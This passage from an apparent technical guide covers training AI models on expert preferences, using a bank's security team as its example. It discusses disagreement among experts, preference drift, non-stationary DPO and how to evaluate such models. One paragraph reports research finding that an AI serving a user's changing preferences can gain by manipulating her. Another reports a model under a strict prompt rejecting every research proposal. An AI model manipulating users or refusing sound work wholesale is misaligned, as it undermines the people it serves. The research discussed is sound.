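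A security team can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding in advance which proposals go to a person. For example, any proposal to disconnect a payroll server within twelve hours of pay day could go to the shift lead, however confident the model is. The rule also needs a default action in case the shift lead doesn't answer, since waiting has the same effect as choosing to watch.

### Whether to settle the disagreement or preserve it

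A reason to settle the disagreement is that the response team has to act. It must either disconnect the server or leave it connected, and that choice shouldn't depend on which analyst is working. CERT/CC accepts that two teams can treat the same flaw differently, but it expects each team to be consistent. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which unresolved disagreements between security managers and analysts made the operations centre less effective.

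Jafari and colleagues argue for preserving disagreement between experts. They say that averaging experts' scores decides which mistakes the system will make and who will suffer from them, even though it looks like neutral arithmetic. If one psychiatrist gives a 2 and another gives a 4, the average is a 3, which neither of them believes. They also doubt that an adjudicator could help, because discussion can produce conformity instead of agreement, and one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin, keeping the ratings for each approach separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review.

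Their objection to averaging is stronger than their objection to adjudication. An adjudicator doesn't have to discover which expert is right. A hospital can adopt a protocol that some of its doctors would not have chosen, and those doctors can follow it without changing their minds. The adjudicator does need the authority to choose, and should choose openly and be able to explain the choice. A majority vote among whoever was available to label cases doesn't meet that standard, although it at least selects an action that somebody supports.

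The organisation can train the model on the settled decision and still keep a record of each expert's choice, reasons and role. For example, the head of incident response might rule that the team will watch an intruder on the payroll server only when at least two people are on duty, and will otherwise isolate the server. Some analysts would have isolated it however many people were on duty, and the organisation can record their reasons beside the ruling for whoever reviews it after the next incident.

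## What to do when the experts' standards change

The organisation may reverse its ruling on when to watch an intruder after its next incident, but its stored preference pairs will still reflect the old ruling. DPO and reward-model training assume that an answer's score never changes, so the model will learn whichever ruling has more pairs.

Preference drift happens when an organisation's experts come to prefer a different answer for the same kind of case. A team's recorded decisions can also change for other reasons, which need different remedies.

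### Changes that can look like drift

Experts' choices may change because they are seeing new kinds of cases, even if their standards haven't changed. Suppose a bank's analysts isolate more servers this year because more of its servers now connect to the payment system. Given last year's cases, they would make the same choices as before. The bank needs preference pairs on the new cases, but its old pairs are still valid. New cases probably also explain REFINE's fall in accuracy on later password-theft alerts.

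The raters may have changed. If a cautious analyst leaves and a more relaxed one takes over the night shift, the team will isolate less often even though neither analyst has changed their mind. The organisation should treat this as a disagreement between the two analysts.

An expert may also be inconsistent, with no trend over time. Given the same facts, the expert might choose to isolate a server on Monday and to watch it on Thursday. Giving recent choices more weight doesn't help in this case, because they are as noisy as the old ones.

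Finally, the model itself may change experts' preferences, because experts who see its suggestions may come to prefer them. An organisation that trains on these experts' choices is partly reinforcing the model's existing tendencies.

### Security professionals who changed their ratings

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested whether security professionals rate the same software flaw consistently over time. They surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the National Vulnerability Database uses for its ratings. CVSS uses a formula to turn eight measures of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity rating of none, low, medium, high or critical. The participants, who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, each scored four flaws from written descriptions.

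Nine months later, 59 of them took a second survey. Each scored two flaws from the first survey and two unfamiliar ones added as distractors. Of these respondents, 68% changed their severity rating for at least one flaw they had scored before. The table shows how the ratings changed.

| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored in a web page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| A server that reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
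| A flaw in Adobe Acrobat triggered by a malformed document | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| A missing protection for browser cookies | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Across all four flaws, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed. The share of people who changed a rating is higher because each person had two chances to do so.

These changes may not be drift. If the profession had become stricter or more lenient, the ratings should have moved mostly in one direction, but 27 rose and 24 fell. If each changed rating were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur more than three-quarters of the time.

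Unclear criteria are a more likely explanation. In the first survey, participants split about 60 to 40 over whether a flaw could affect other components, for all five flaws the researchers analysed on this measure. For the malicious code stored in a web page, 58% answered that a victim has to do something for the attack to work. This is correct according to the official examples, because the victim has to visit the page, but about 30% of participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Someone who is unsure how to apply a measure could easily answer differently nine months later.

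The 43% probably overstates how often professionals change their ratings in ordinary work, because Wunder and colleagues chose some of the repeated flaws for their inconsistent scores in the first survey. The study also can't rule out drift completely, since some participants may have become stricter and others more lenient, changes that would cancel out in the totals. Nobody rescored the flaws after a day or a week, so we don't know how many ratings would have changed that soon.

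### How repeated cases separate drift from noise

An organisation can fill that gap by repeating cases at both short and long intervals. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 members of the public. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session appeared twice, and the same six were repeated in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

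On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), so the time between sessions explained little of the variation.

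A security team could check whether its standards have changed by using 20 old cases whose facts and options stay fixed. Suppose ten analysts judge them all, then judge them again a week later, mixed in with other cases. If 24 of the 200 choices reverse, 13 towards isolating and 11 towards watching, the team's ordinary rate of inconsistency is about 12%. Now suppose that six months later, 50 choices differ from the original ones, 42 of them towards watching. Inconsistency alone would be very unlikely to produce a change this large and one-sided.

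The team then has to find out why. The table shows what each cause would do to the answers on these unchanged cases.

| Cause | Effect on repeated cases |
|---|---|
| New kinds of cases | Experts give the same answers as before. |
| New raters | Long-serving experts give the same answers, but newcomers differ from them. |
| Random inconsistency | Answers change in both directions, about as often after a week as after six months. |
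| Influence of the model | Answers move towards the model's suggestions, mainly among experts who use it. |
| Preference drift | Several experts' answers move the same way, including those of experts who don't use the model. |

The team should also ask the analysts what changed their minds. In the kidney study, many participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

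### Experts who come to prefer the model's suggestions

People are easily swayed by suggested labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations, five to an excerpt. When the annotators could not see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels it had suggested. When they could see them, that rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, measured against the annotators' labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model had not changed.

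Those annotators were crowdworkers, and experts may be harder to sway. But AI can also lead people to change answers they have already given. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time.

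An AI's suggestions can keep influencing people after the suggestions stop. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI. Participants kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that a warning about AI errors reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

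SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner at the Canadian children's hospital who reads kidney ultrasounds almost daily. She oversaw a trial of an AI model whose predictions played no part in patients' care. Over three years, she learned to anticipate the predictions, and the share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%. The hospital attributes the fall to her exposure to the model and considers it an improvement. This is weak evidence of cause because it involves one clinician and no comparison group, but it suggests that experts can learn something useful from a model.

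An organisation may adopt a standard that its experts picked up from the model, but it shouldn't count their agreement as independent evidence that the model is right.

A simple precaution is to record the expert's choice before showing them the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when using language models to help label text. This prevents the model's suggestion from influencing that choice, but past suggestions may already have shaped the judgement of an analyst who has used the model for a year. SickKids suggests limiting a clinician's exposure to a model when that clinician provides most of the critical care. A security team could similarly have one or two senior analysts work without the model, then compare their choices on the repeated cases with everyone else's.

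### Non-stationary DPO

If the standard really has changed, the organisation can give old pairs less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a version of DPO for this purpose, which they first posted in 2024. They call it non-stationary DPO. It starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on the time, t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid( r(A, t) − r(B, t) )

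The aim is to learn the scores at the current time, T. The method doesn't try to model how they changed. It multiplies each pair's ordinary DPO loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) · log sigmoid(margin)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Pairs from the latest time step have a weight of 1, those from the step before γ, and those from the step before that γ². Each pair's weight also scales its gradient, so an old pair changes the model less than a recent one. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

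Son and colleagues proved a limit, for a simplified type of policy, on how far the trained policy's average score can fall below that of the best policy under today's standard. Halving this limit takes about 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times for typical guarantees that assume a fixed standard. More total drift makes the limit looser.

The guarantee requires enough pairs in every time step, which an organisation won't have for a decision it faces twice a year. The best gamma also depends on how much the standard has drifted in total, and the organisation is unlikely to know that.

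The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with training pairs spread over 100 time steps. All the changes in preference were artificial. In one test, the preferences came from opinion surveys and moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

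In other tests, the researchers switched from one automatic scorer to another partway through the data. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. On one dataset, the two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer. They also performed equally well when there was no drift, so discounting did no harm there.

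These results probably overstate how well the method works. In one set of tests, the researchers used the known date of the switch to set gamma. They also measured how well the model ranked pairs of answers, not the quality of the answers it wrote.

No published study appears to have tested non-stationary DPO on experts' real, dated decisions. The kidney study comes closest to testing the underlying problem, because its choices were real and dated. In three of four comparisons, models trained on one session became less accurate over later sessions for the least consistent participants. But the study's participants were not experts, it lasted only days, and the researchers didn't test discounting older choices.

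### A standard reversed three months ago

Suppose a bank has 24 months of pairs on compromised payroll servers, with the same number each month. For the first 21 months its experts always chose to isolate the server. Three months ago the bank reversed its standard, and they have chosen to watch ever since. Without discounting, the new standard has 3/24 of the weight, or 12.5%. With monthly discounting, its share is:

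(1 − γ³) / (1 − γ²⁴)

The table also shows how often the best policy would recommend watching, assuming the reference model recommends each action half the time, beta is 0.1, and nothing in the cases reveals their date.

| Gamma | Weight on the new standard | Total weight, in months of pairs | Recommends watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 12.5% | 24 | almost never |
| 0.9 | 29% | 9.2 | 0.02% |
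| 0.8 | 49% | 5.0 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 3.3 | over 99% |

A gamma of 0.9 more than doubles the weight on the new standard but hardly changes the model's advice, because a low beta exaggerates whichever standard has more weight. At that setting, the new standard outweighs the old one only after about six months in force. A gamma of 0.7 changes the advice straight away, but only about three months' worth of data counts.

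If the bank applies the same discount to all its pairs, it also gives less weight to data it could still use, such as older decisions about phishing emails, for which the standard hasn't changed. It would do better to discount only the kind of decision whose standard has changed.

### Other ways to update the training data

The bank could use several other methods. The table applies each one to the same 24 months.

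| Method | Result for the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, which drops pairs older than a set age | A three-month window contains only the new standard. A six-month window is half old. | It depends heavily on the window's length. |
| Relabelling old cases | All 24 months can support the new standard. | It takes experts' time. |
| Putting the policy in force in each prompt | The model can use all 24 months and learn why the answers differ. | The change has to be in writing, and the model may ignore it. |
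| Retraining after a known rule change | The bank removes or relabels only the pairs the rule affects. | It misses changes that nobody announced. |

Son and colleagues compared discounting with sliding windows in a small synthetic test. A window that matched the most recent stable period did about as well as discounting but needed more training to get there. Longer windows included older pairs that conflicted with the new standard, and did worse. Discounting worked well over a wide range of gammas, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows when the standard changed. If the bank knows the date, it can remove the affected pairs from before it.

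Organisations that collect ratings can turn them into preference pairs by comparing only ratings given close together in time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this because it assumes that a person's standard is roughly constant over a short period. If an analyst gives every response a lower score in June than in January, the preferred response in each pair stays the same. This helps when a rater has become stricter overall, but not when the rater has changed their mind about which response is better.

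Relabelling old cases preserves the most information. The expert rereads the facts of each case and chooses again under the new standard, which is possible only if the organisation kept a full, dated record. At 18 minutes per judgement, as in the nurse practitioners' study, 100 cases would take 30 hours. The bank could start with a sample of 20 and continue only if many answers change. It should also keep the original choices, in case it later reverses the new standard.

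Putting the policy in the prompt is appealing because it turns two contradictory choices into two consistent ones made under different rules. Son and colleagues tried something similar by adding the time step to each prompt, but it made no meaningful difference. A time step's number doesn't describe what changed, and the model had never seen the final number in training. The wording of a rule gives the model much more information, so "Watch only with two people on duty" might help where "policy version 5" would not, although this test doesn't show that.

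After a known rule change, the bank should also check which model its training starts from. If it first ran SFT on closed tickets, the resulting model has already learned to imitate the old decisions. The bank can avoid having to undo that training by correcting the SFT examples and starting again from an earlier model. Until the new model is ready, a fixed control can block advice that breaks the new rule. A written skill is quicker to update than a model, and REFINE can learn a new one from a fresh sample of alerts.

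### Old examples of rare, severe incidents

Discounting is most harmful where the organisation has the fewest examples. Suppose the bank's only ransomware attack falls in the twentieth month, counting back from the present. At a gamma of 0.9, pairs from that attack have 14% of their original weight. At 0.7 they have about 0.1%, and a sliding window would have dropped them. The model would then learn almost entirely from routine alerts, and might handle an attack that could close the bank as if it were routine.

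The age of these pairs matters less than whether the experts would still make the same choices. There are usually few enough to check by hand. Three senior analysts could each review 12 old cases in under four hours. The bank can then restore full weight to the pairs they confirm and relabel the ones they reject. It can also give all the reviewed pairs a new date, since they now reflect the current standard.

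The reviewers should check whether the facts of each old case still apply. An old decision to keep a server running may have depended on a backup system that the bank has since replaced. The experts can update the case description and choose again, but they should label the result as a reconstructed case.

### Which preferences should count

Discounting assumes that the latest preferences are the right ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question whether any simple rule of this kind can work. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should respect her earlier wish or her current one.

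Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve, and find problems with all of them. A system that serves a user's original preferences may hold her to a view she has good reason to abandon. One that serves her preferences at each moment may benefit from making her easier to please, and using her final preferences to judge everything can reward manipulation even more. A stricter rule lets the system act only if every version of her would prefer the result to having no AI at all, but in many situations this leaves it unable to do anything.

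A model trained once on a fixed set of pairs can't change the analysts' minds during training, so the risk of deliberate influence is lower, but the model could still hold people to an old view. Son and colleagues point out that even their method gives future users a model based on past preferences. Retraining doesn't necessarily solve this. If analysts have spent a year following a model that always recommends isolation, their recorded choices may favour isolation because the model did. Training on those choices would reinforce the old standard. Choices from experts who don't use the model are therefore worth collecting even when nobody suspects drift.

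### Who may declare a change

Unlike Alice, an organisation can give someone the authority to decide which standard applies. A trend in analysts' choices shouldn't be enough to change the standard. Overworked analysts might gradually start to dismiss alerts they would once have investigated, and a system that discounts old pairs and retrains every month would learn this lower standard even though no manager had approved it.

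When the repeated cases show drift, the head of incident response should see the evidence and hear the analysts' reasons. If the analysts have learned something, for example that intruders now spread faster, the organisation can adopt their standard and update the pairs. If they are being less thorough because the team is short of staff, the organisation can keep the old standard, leave the recent choices out of training and hire more people. Changes that affect legal duties or employees' pay also need approval from whoever is responsible for them.

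When an organisation declares a change in standards, it should state which decisions the change covers, when it takes effect and the reason for it. Some changes should also have an end date. For example, a retailer might forbid its team to disconnect payment systems in the week before Christmas unless an attack is already spreading. If the retailer trained a model on that week's choices without recording the temporary rule, the model could still tend to leave those systems connected in January.

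## How to tell whether a model has learned the experts' judgement

Most tests of a model trained on an organisation's current standard measure only whether it agrees with the experts. The organisation should also ask whether the model agrees for reasons that carry over to new cases, and whether the experts were right.

### When the three answers come apart

Suppose the bank finds an intruder on its payroll server. Its expert analysts decide to watch the intruder. The trained model, which wasn't given their decision, also recommends watching.

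The bank then changes one fact in the case file, leaving a single analyst on duty instead of a full team. The analysts say they would now isolate the server, but the model still recommends watching it. A full team happened to be on duty in nearly all the payroll cases the model was trained on, so the experts nearly always chose to watch, and the model learned to link that choice with payroll servers instead of with staffing.

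A week later, the bank discovers that a software update had switched off the second approval for changes to bank details. The analysts had assumed the approval was working, and nobody had checked. The intruder could have redirected the salaries, so by the bank's own standard the team should have isolated the server, and both the experts and the model were wrong.

This case would count as a success on an agreement score, and a model that recommended isolation would count as a failure, even though isolation was the better decision.

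### The agreement ceiling

Experts' mistakes limit how well even a perfect model can score. Suppose two experts choose between two options, and each matches the organisation's true standard with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both match the standard or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If the experts agree on 80% of cases, p is about 0.89. A model that followed the standard perfectly would therefore score about 89% against one expert's labels, because that expert would be wrong on the other 11%. A model that matched the standard 95% of the time would score about 85%. Better labels raise the maximum score, so a perfect model would score about 96% against the majority vote of three such experts.

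The calculation depends on assumptions that often fail:

- **Some cases are harder than others.** Suppose the experts never err on 60% of cases and guess on the other 40%. They still agree 80% of the time, but each matches the standard only 80% of the time, so that is the ceiling.
- **Experts share a mistake.** Suppose both misread the same guideline and get the same 10% of cases wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. With 80% agreement overall, a perfect model would score about 79%, while a model that had learned the misreading would score about 89%.
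- **One expert is more reliable.** If one matches the standard 95% of the time, 80% agreement means the other matches it about 83% of the time. The ceiling depends on whose labels the test uses.
- **There is no shared standard.** Two experts with different professional approaches can each be perfectly consistent. A model could then score 100% against one of them, but no model could do so against both.

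The 89% figure is therefore a rough guide. A model that scores well above it may have learned one person's habits, so the organisation should test it against someone else's labels.

### How TASTE measured agreement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. It illustrates how much effort it takes to get reliable labels for a judgement when there are no reference answers to check them against.

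Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their differences in pairs, and then scored them again.

Baig and colleagues checked a label by comparing one researcher's preference with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The table shows how often these preferences agreed for proposals that answered the same question.

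| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and were strongly confident. It was 68% in those cases, but there were only 65 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be luck. Counting only comparisons where the proposals' scores differed by at least two points raised agreement by another 15 percentage points.

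The final benchmark contains 92 pairs from 50 proposals. It includes only preferences that passed both filters, and no proposal appears in more than ten pairs. The filters make the labels more reliable, but they also remove the close calls. A security team that built its test this way would learn little about how its model handles contested incidents.

The usual figure for human performance on these pairs, 77%, is an estimate, because for many pairs no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. For 85 pairs, Baig and colleagues compared one score for each proposal from the other discussion pair, sometimes given by two different people. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. This check is more direct but covers little more than half the benchmark. Both figures measure whether researchers agree with each other,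 not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research.

### How the models did

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

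The models' errors are more informative than their ranking. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setup, it got only about a quarter right on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

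Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. These shortcuts can raise agreement on familiar cases without raising it on new ones.

Both the researchers and the models might have reached different conclusions with more time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per answer. Each model also worked alone, while the researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final scores. Before those conversations, the researchers barely agreed with each other. The fairest conclusion is that the models predicted these preferences less well than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs.

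A model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily bad at the work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, scoring the results of the experiments they designed. The best expert attempts used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different task from choosing between proposals, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other. But an organisation that can measure results should do so, because a model that disagrees with its experts may sometimes be right.

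### Quality or an institution's habits

Training on past decisions can greatly increase agreement. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' publication decisions in eight fields. They reduced each published article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theory, then trained models with SFT to predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples. All the test articles appeared after June 2025.

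Guessing would score 25%. The best of the trained models in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while two leading models without this training averaged 31% and 34%. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model, with 4 billion parameters | 59.2% |
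| Majority vote of the experts, excluding ties | 41.6% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading models without this training | 31.1% |

This is strong evidence that past decisions contain something a small model can learn and a general-purpose model doesn't already know, but weaker evidence that the trained model judges better than the editors. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority vote left out 31 of the 120 pitches because of ties. The experts also judged without the methods and results, which they would normally read before deciding.

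The trained model's lead also shrank when the task was to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier. A trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same model without training and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. So general-purpose models could already rank pitches fairly well. They mostly lacked knowledge of where the journals set the boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 leading models never placed a pitch in the lowest tier.

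Knowing those lines helps predict what journals will publish, but it isn't the same as recognising good research. A journal may favour certain topics, established theories or particular ways of describing a contribution. Gong and colleagues accept that journal tier is only a proxy for merit, and that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work. They argue that because untrained models scored near chance, the trained ones didn't simply rely on surface cues. That argument is incomplete, since a model could learn from thousands of examples which cues matter to these journals, even if it couldn't have guessed them beforehand.

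Two of their tests help to separate the possibilities. When the researchers cut the pitches to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The two had scored similarly on the full pitches, but the smaller one depended heavily on the framing and wording that had been removed. In the other test, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. The model trained on older articles placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, probably because it had learned the standard of its period and journals had since become more selective.

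To find out whether a model has learned to judge quality, researchers would need an outcome that the journals didn't decide, such as whether a finding held up when other scientists repeated the study. The institution's habits are part of what a security team wants its model to learn, but the team still has to check whether those habits protect the organisation.

### Why accuracy misleads when serious cases are rare

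A model can score well on accuracy while missing every real threat. One of REFINE's later test sets contained five real threats among 150 alerts, so a model that dismissed every alert would have been about 97% accurate.

| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Threats caught | Alerts left for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 96.7% | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Escalates 15 alerts, including all the threats | 93.3% | 5 of 5 | 15 |
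| Escalates everything | 3.3% | 5 of 5 | 150 |

The first model is the most accurate of the three, but it is useless. If missing a threat costs the organisation 100 times as much as checking a harmless alert, the first model's mistakes cost 500 units and the second's cost 10. On REFINE's alerts, the model without a skill scored 88.7%, well below the score for dismissing every alert, but it caught every threat.

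A test should therefore report recall together with the share of harmless cases the model wrongly escalates, because either number alone is easy to improve at the expense of the other. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 leading models judged whether 1,099 machine-learning research proposals had sound methods. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. A stricter prompt cut that to 19.9%, but the share of good proposals they recognised also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

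Rare cases also make a good result hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 5% of threats, a team needs to see it catch 59 threats out of 59. At five threats per 150 alerts, that would take about 1,770 alerts. It is more practical to collect threats separately, including from attack exercises, and report the results apart from those on everyday alerts.

### A test protocol

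The organisation should train the model on cases before a certain date and test it on later ones. A random split would put alerts from the same incident on both sides, and the model could score well by recognising them. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) split one emergency triage dataset by date, with 10,000 patients seen between 2014 and 2016 for training and 1,000 seen between 2017 and 2019 for testing. In another dataset, the training patients came from one hospital and the test patients from a different one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026.

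The team should use cases outside the final test to choose beta, compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. If it tries 20 versions on the final test and reports the best score, luck will inflate that score, as it could have for the best of the 19 models on TASTE.

**The comparison should be blind.** Experts who did not label the training pairs should see the model's recommendation beside a human expert's, in random order and without names. The Stanford grading study compared models with each other this way. Including a human's decision also shows how often experts prefer a colleague's decision to the model's. The judges should see only the facts available when the decision was made. Ho and colleagues took their main labels from reviewers who had read the full papers, including results hidden from the models, so they asked other experts to judge 327 of the proposals from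 the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts called unsound.

This comparison also helps show whether the original experts were right. If the model disagrees with them on 40 of 200 cases and the judges prefer its answer in 15 of those, the 15 may be errors by the experts rather than the model. The judges should also review a sample of cases where the model and the experts agreed. Otherwise nobody would recheck a case like the payroll server with its second approval switched off.

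**A good test needs a strong baseline.** The trained model should beat a current general-purpose model that has good instructions, the organisation's written policy and relevant past cases. A model with only a bare prompt is too easy to beat. In the triage study, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 40 similar past cases for each new patient. This raised its accuracy at a second hospital from 52.0% to 71.8%, while a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.9%. On records from later years, GPT-4o with past cases scored 67.8% and the fine-tuned model 63.7%. A team could therefore spend months training a small model that is less accurate than a larger one given similar past cases. The study doesn't prove that examples in a prompt are better than training, because GPT-4o is a much larger model.

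The team should try several prompts for the baseline, and have it both score answers singly and compare them directly. AI judges did much better against the reward model trained on scientists' ratings when they compared answers directly. The trained model and the baseline should then judge the same cases, because the cases where only one is right show which is more accurate. If the trained model alone is right on 24 of 200 cases and the baseline alone on 12, the trained model is six percentage points ahead. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time, so the team should test more cases before paying to maintain the trained model.

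Severe and contested cases need separate scores. For severe cases, the main measures are recall and how often the model recommends something dangerous. For contested cases, agreement with the majority means little, because another panel might have voted the other way. Better measures are whether experts find the recommendation acceptable and whether the system sends the case to a person.

A trained model's confidence may help the team decide which cases people should see. In the publication study, the trained models averaged about 95% accuracy on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. GPT-5.5, without the training, was severely overconfident. A model trained with DPO at a low beta may be overconfident too, so the team has to measure this for its own model before using its confidence this way.

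Changed-context pairs test the model on two versions of a case that differ in a single fact. Only some changes should alter the decision, so experts need to judge both versions to establish which ones should.

| Change to the payroll case | Bank's experts | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst on duty instead of a full team | Isolate instead of watch | The model ignores staffing. |
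| Second approval switched off | Isolate instead of watch | The model has learned to watch payroll servers whatever the controls. |
| A different administrator's name | Still watch | The model is reacting to an irrelevant personal detail. |
| The two options in the opposite order | Still watch | The model favours a position. |

Lee and colleagues used this method to look for bias. They took 205 patient records, removed those with too much missing information, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining record that differed only in the patient's sex and race. Models' urgency ratings changed with the patient's sex, and the change was larger for some racial groups. An accuracy score could not have shown this, because each real patient appears in the records only once.

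**Later outcomes can help test the model's judgement where they exist.** For some decisions, the organisation eventually finds out what was true, such as whether an alert came from a real intruder. But analysts rarely investigate alerts they have dismissed, so their records will omit many missed threats. The team can have people investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. If the model dismisses 1,000 alerts and a check of 100 of them finds no threats, there could still be about 30 threats among the 1,000. Choices between isolating and watching can't be checked this way, so the team has to rely more on blind expert judgement for those.

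The organisation can collect much of this evidence by running the model on live cases for a few months without showing its recommendations to analysts. The organisation will then have later cases, human decisions and some outcomes that the model hasn't influenced.

The results may support different conclusions. In this invented example, the bank compares its trained model with a well-prompted general model and a second expert.

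| Test | Trained model | Prompted model | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the first expert on 200 ordinary later cases | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Severe cases caught, out of 60 | 49 | 57 | 58 |
| Correct change of decision when a relevant fact changed, out of 40 | 17 | 30 | 35 |
| Same decision when an irrelevant fact changed, out of 40 | 38 | 36 | 39 |

The trained model agrees with the first expert more often than a colleague does, but it misses 11 severe cases and usually fails to change its answer when an important fact changes. It has probably learned what that expert usually decides in ordinary cases. The bank could let it suggest decisions on routine alerts, but should not use it for incidents like the payroll intrusion. Before training again, the bank should have its experts label new pairs in which staffing and payment controls vary, then test the next model on cases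 that neither version has seen.
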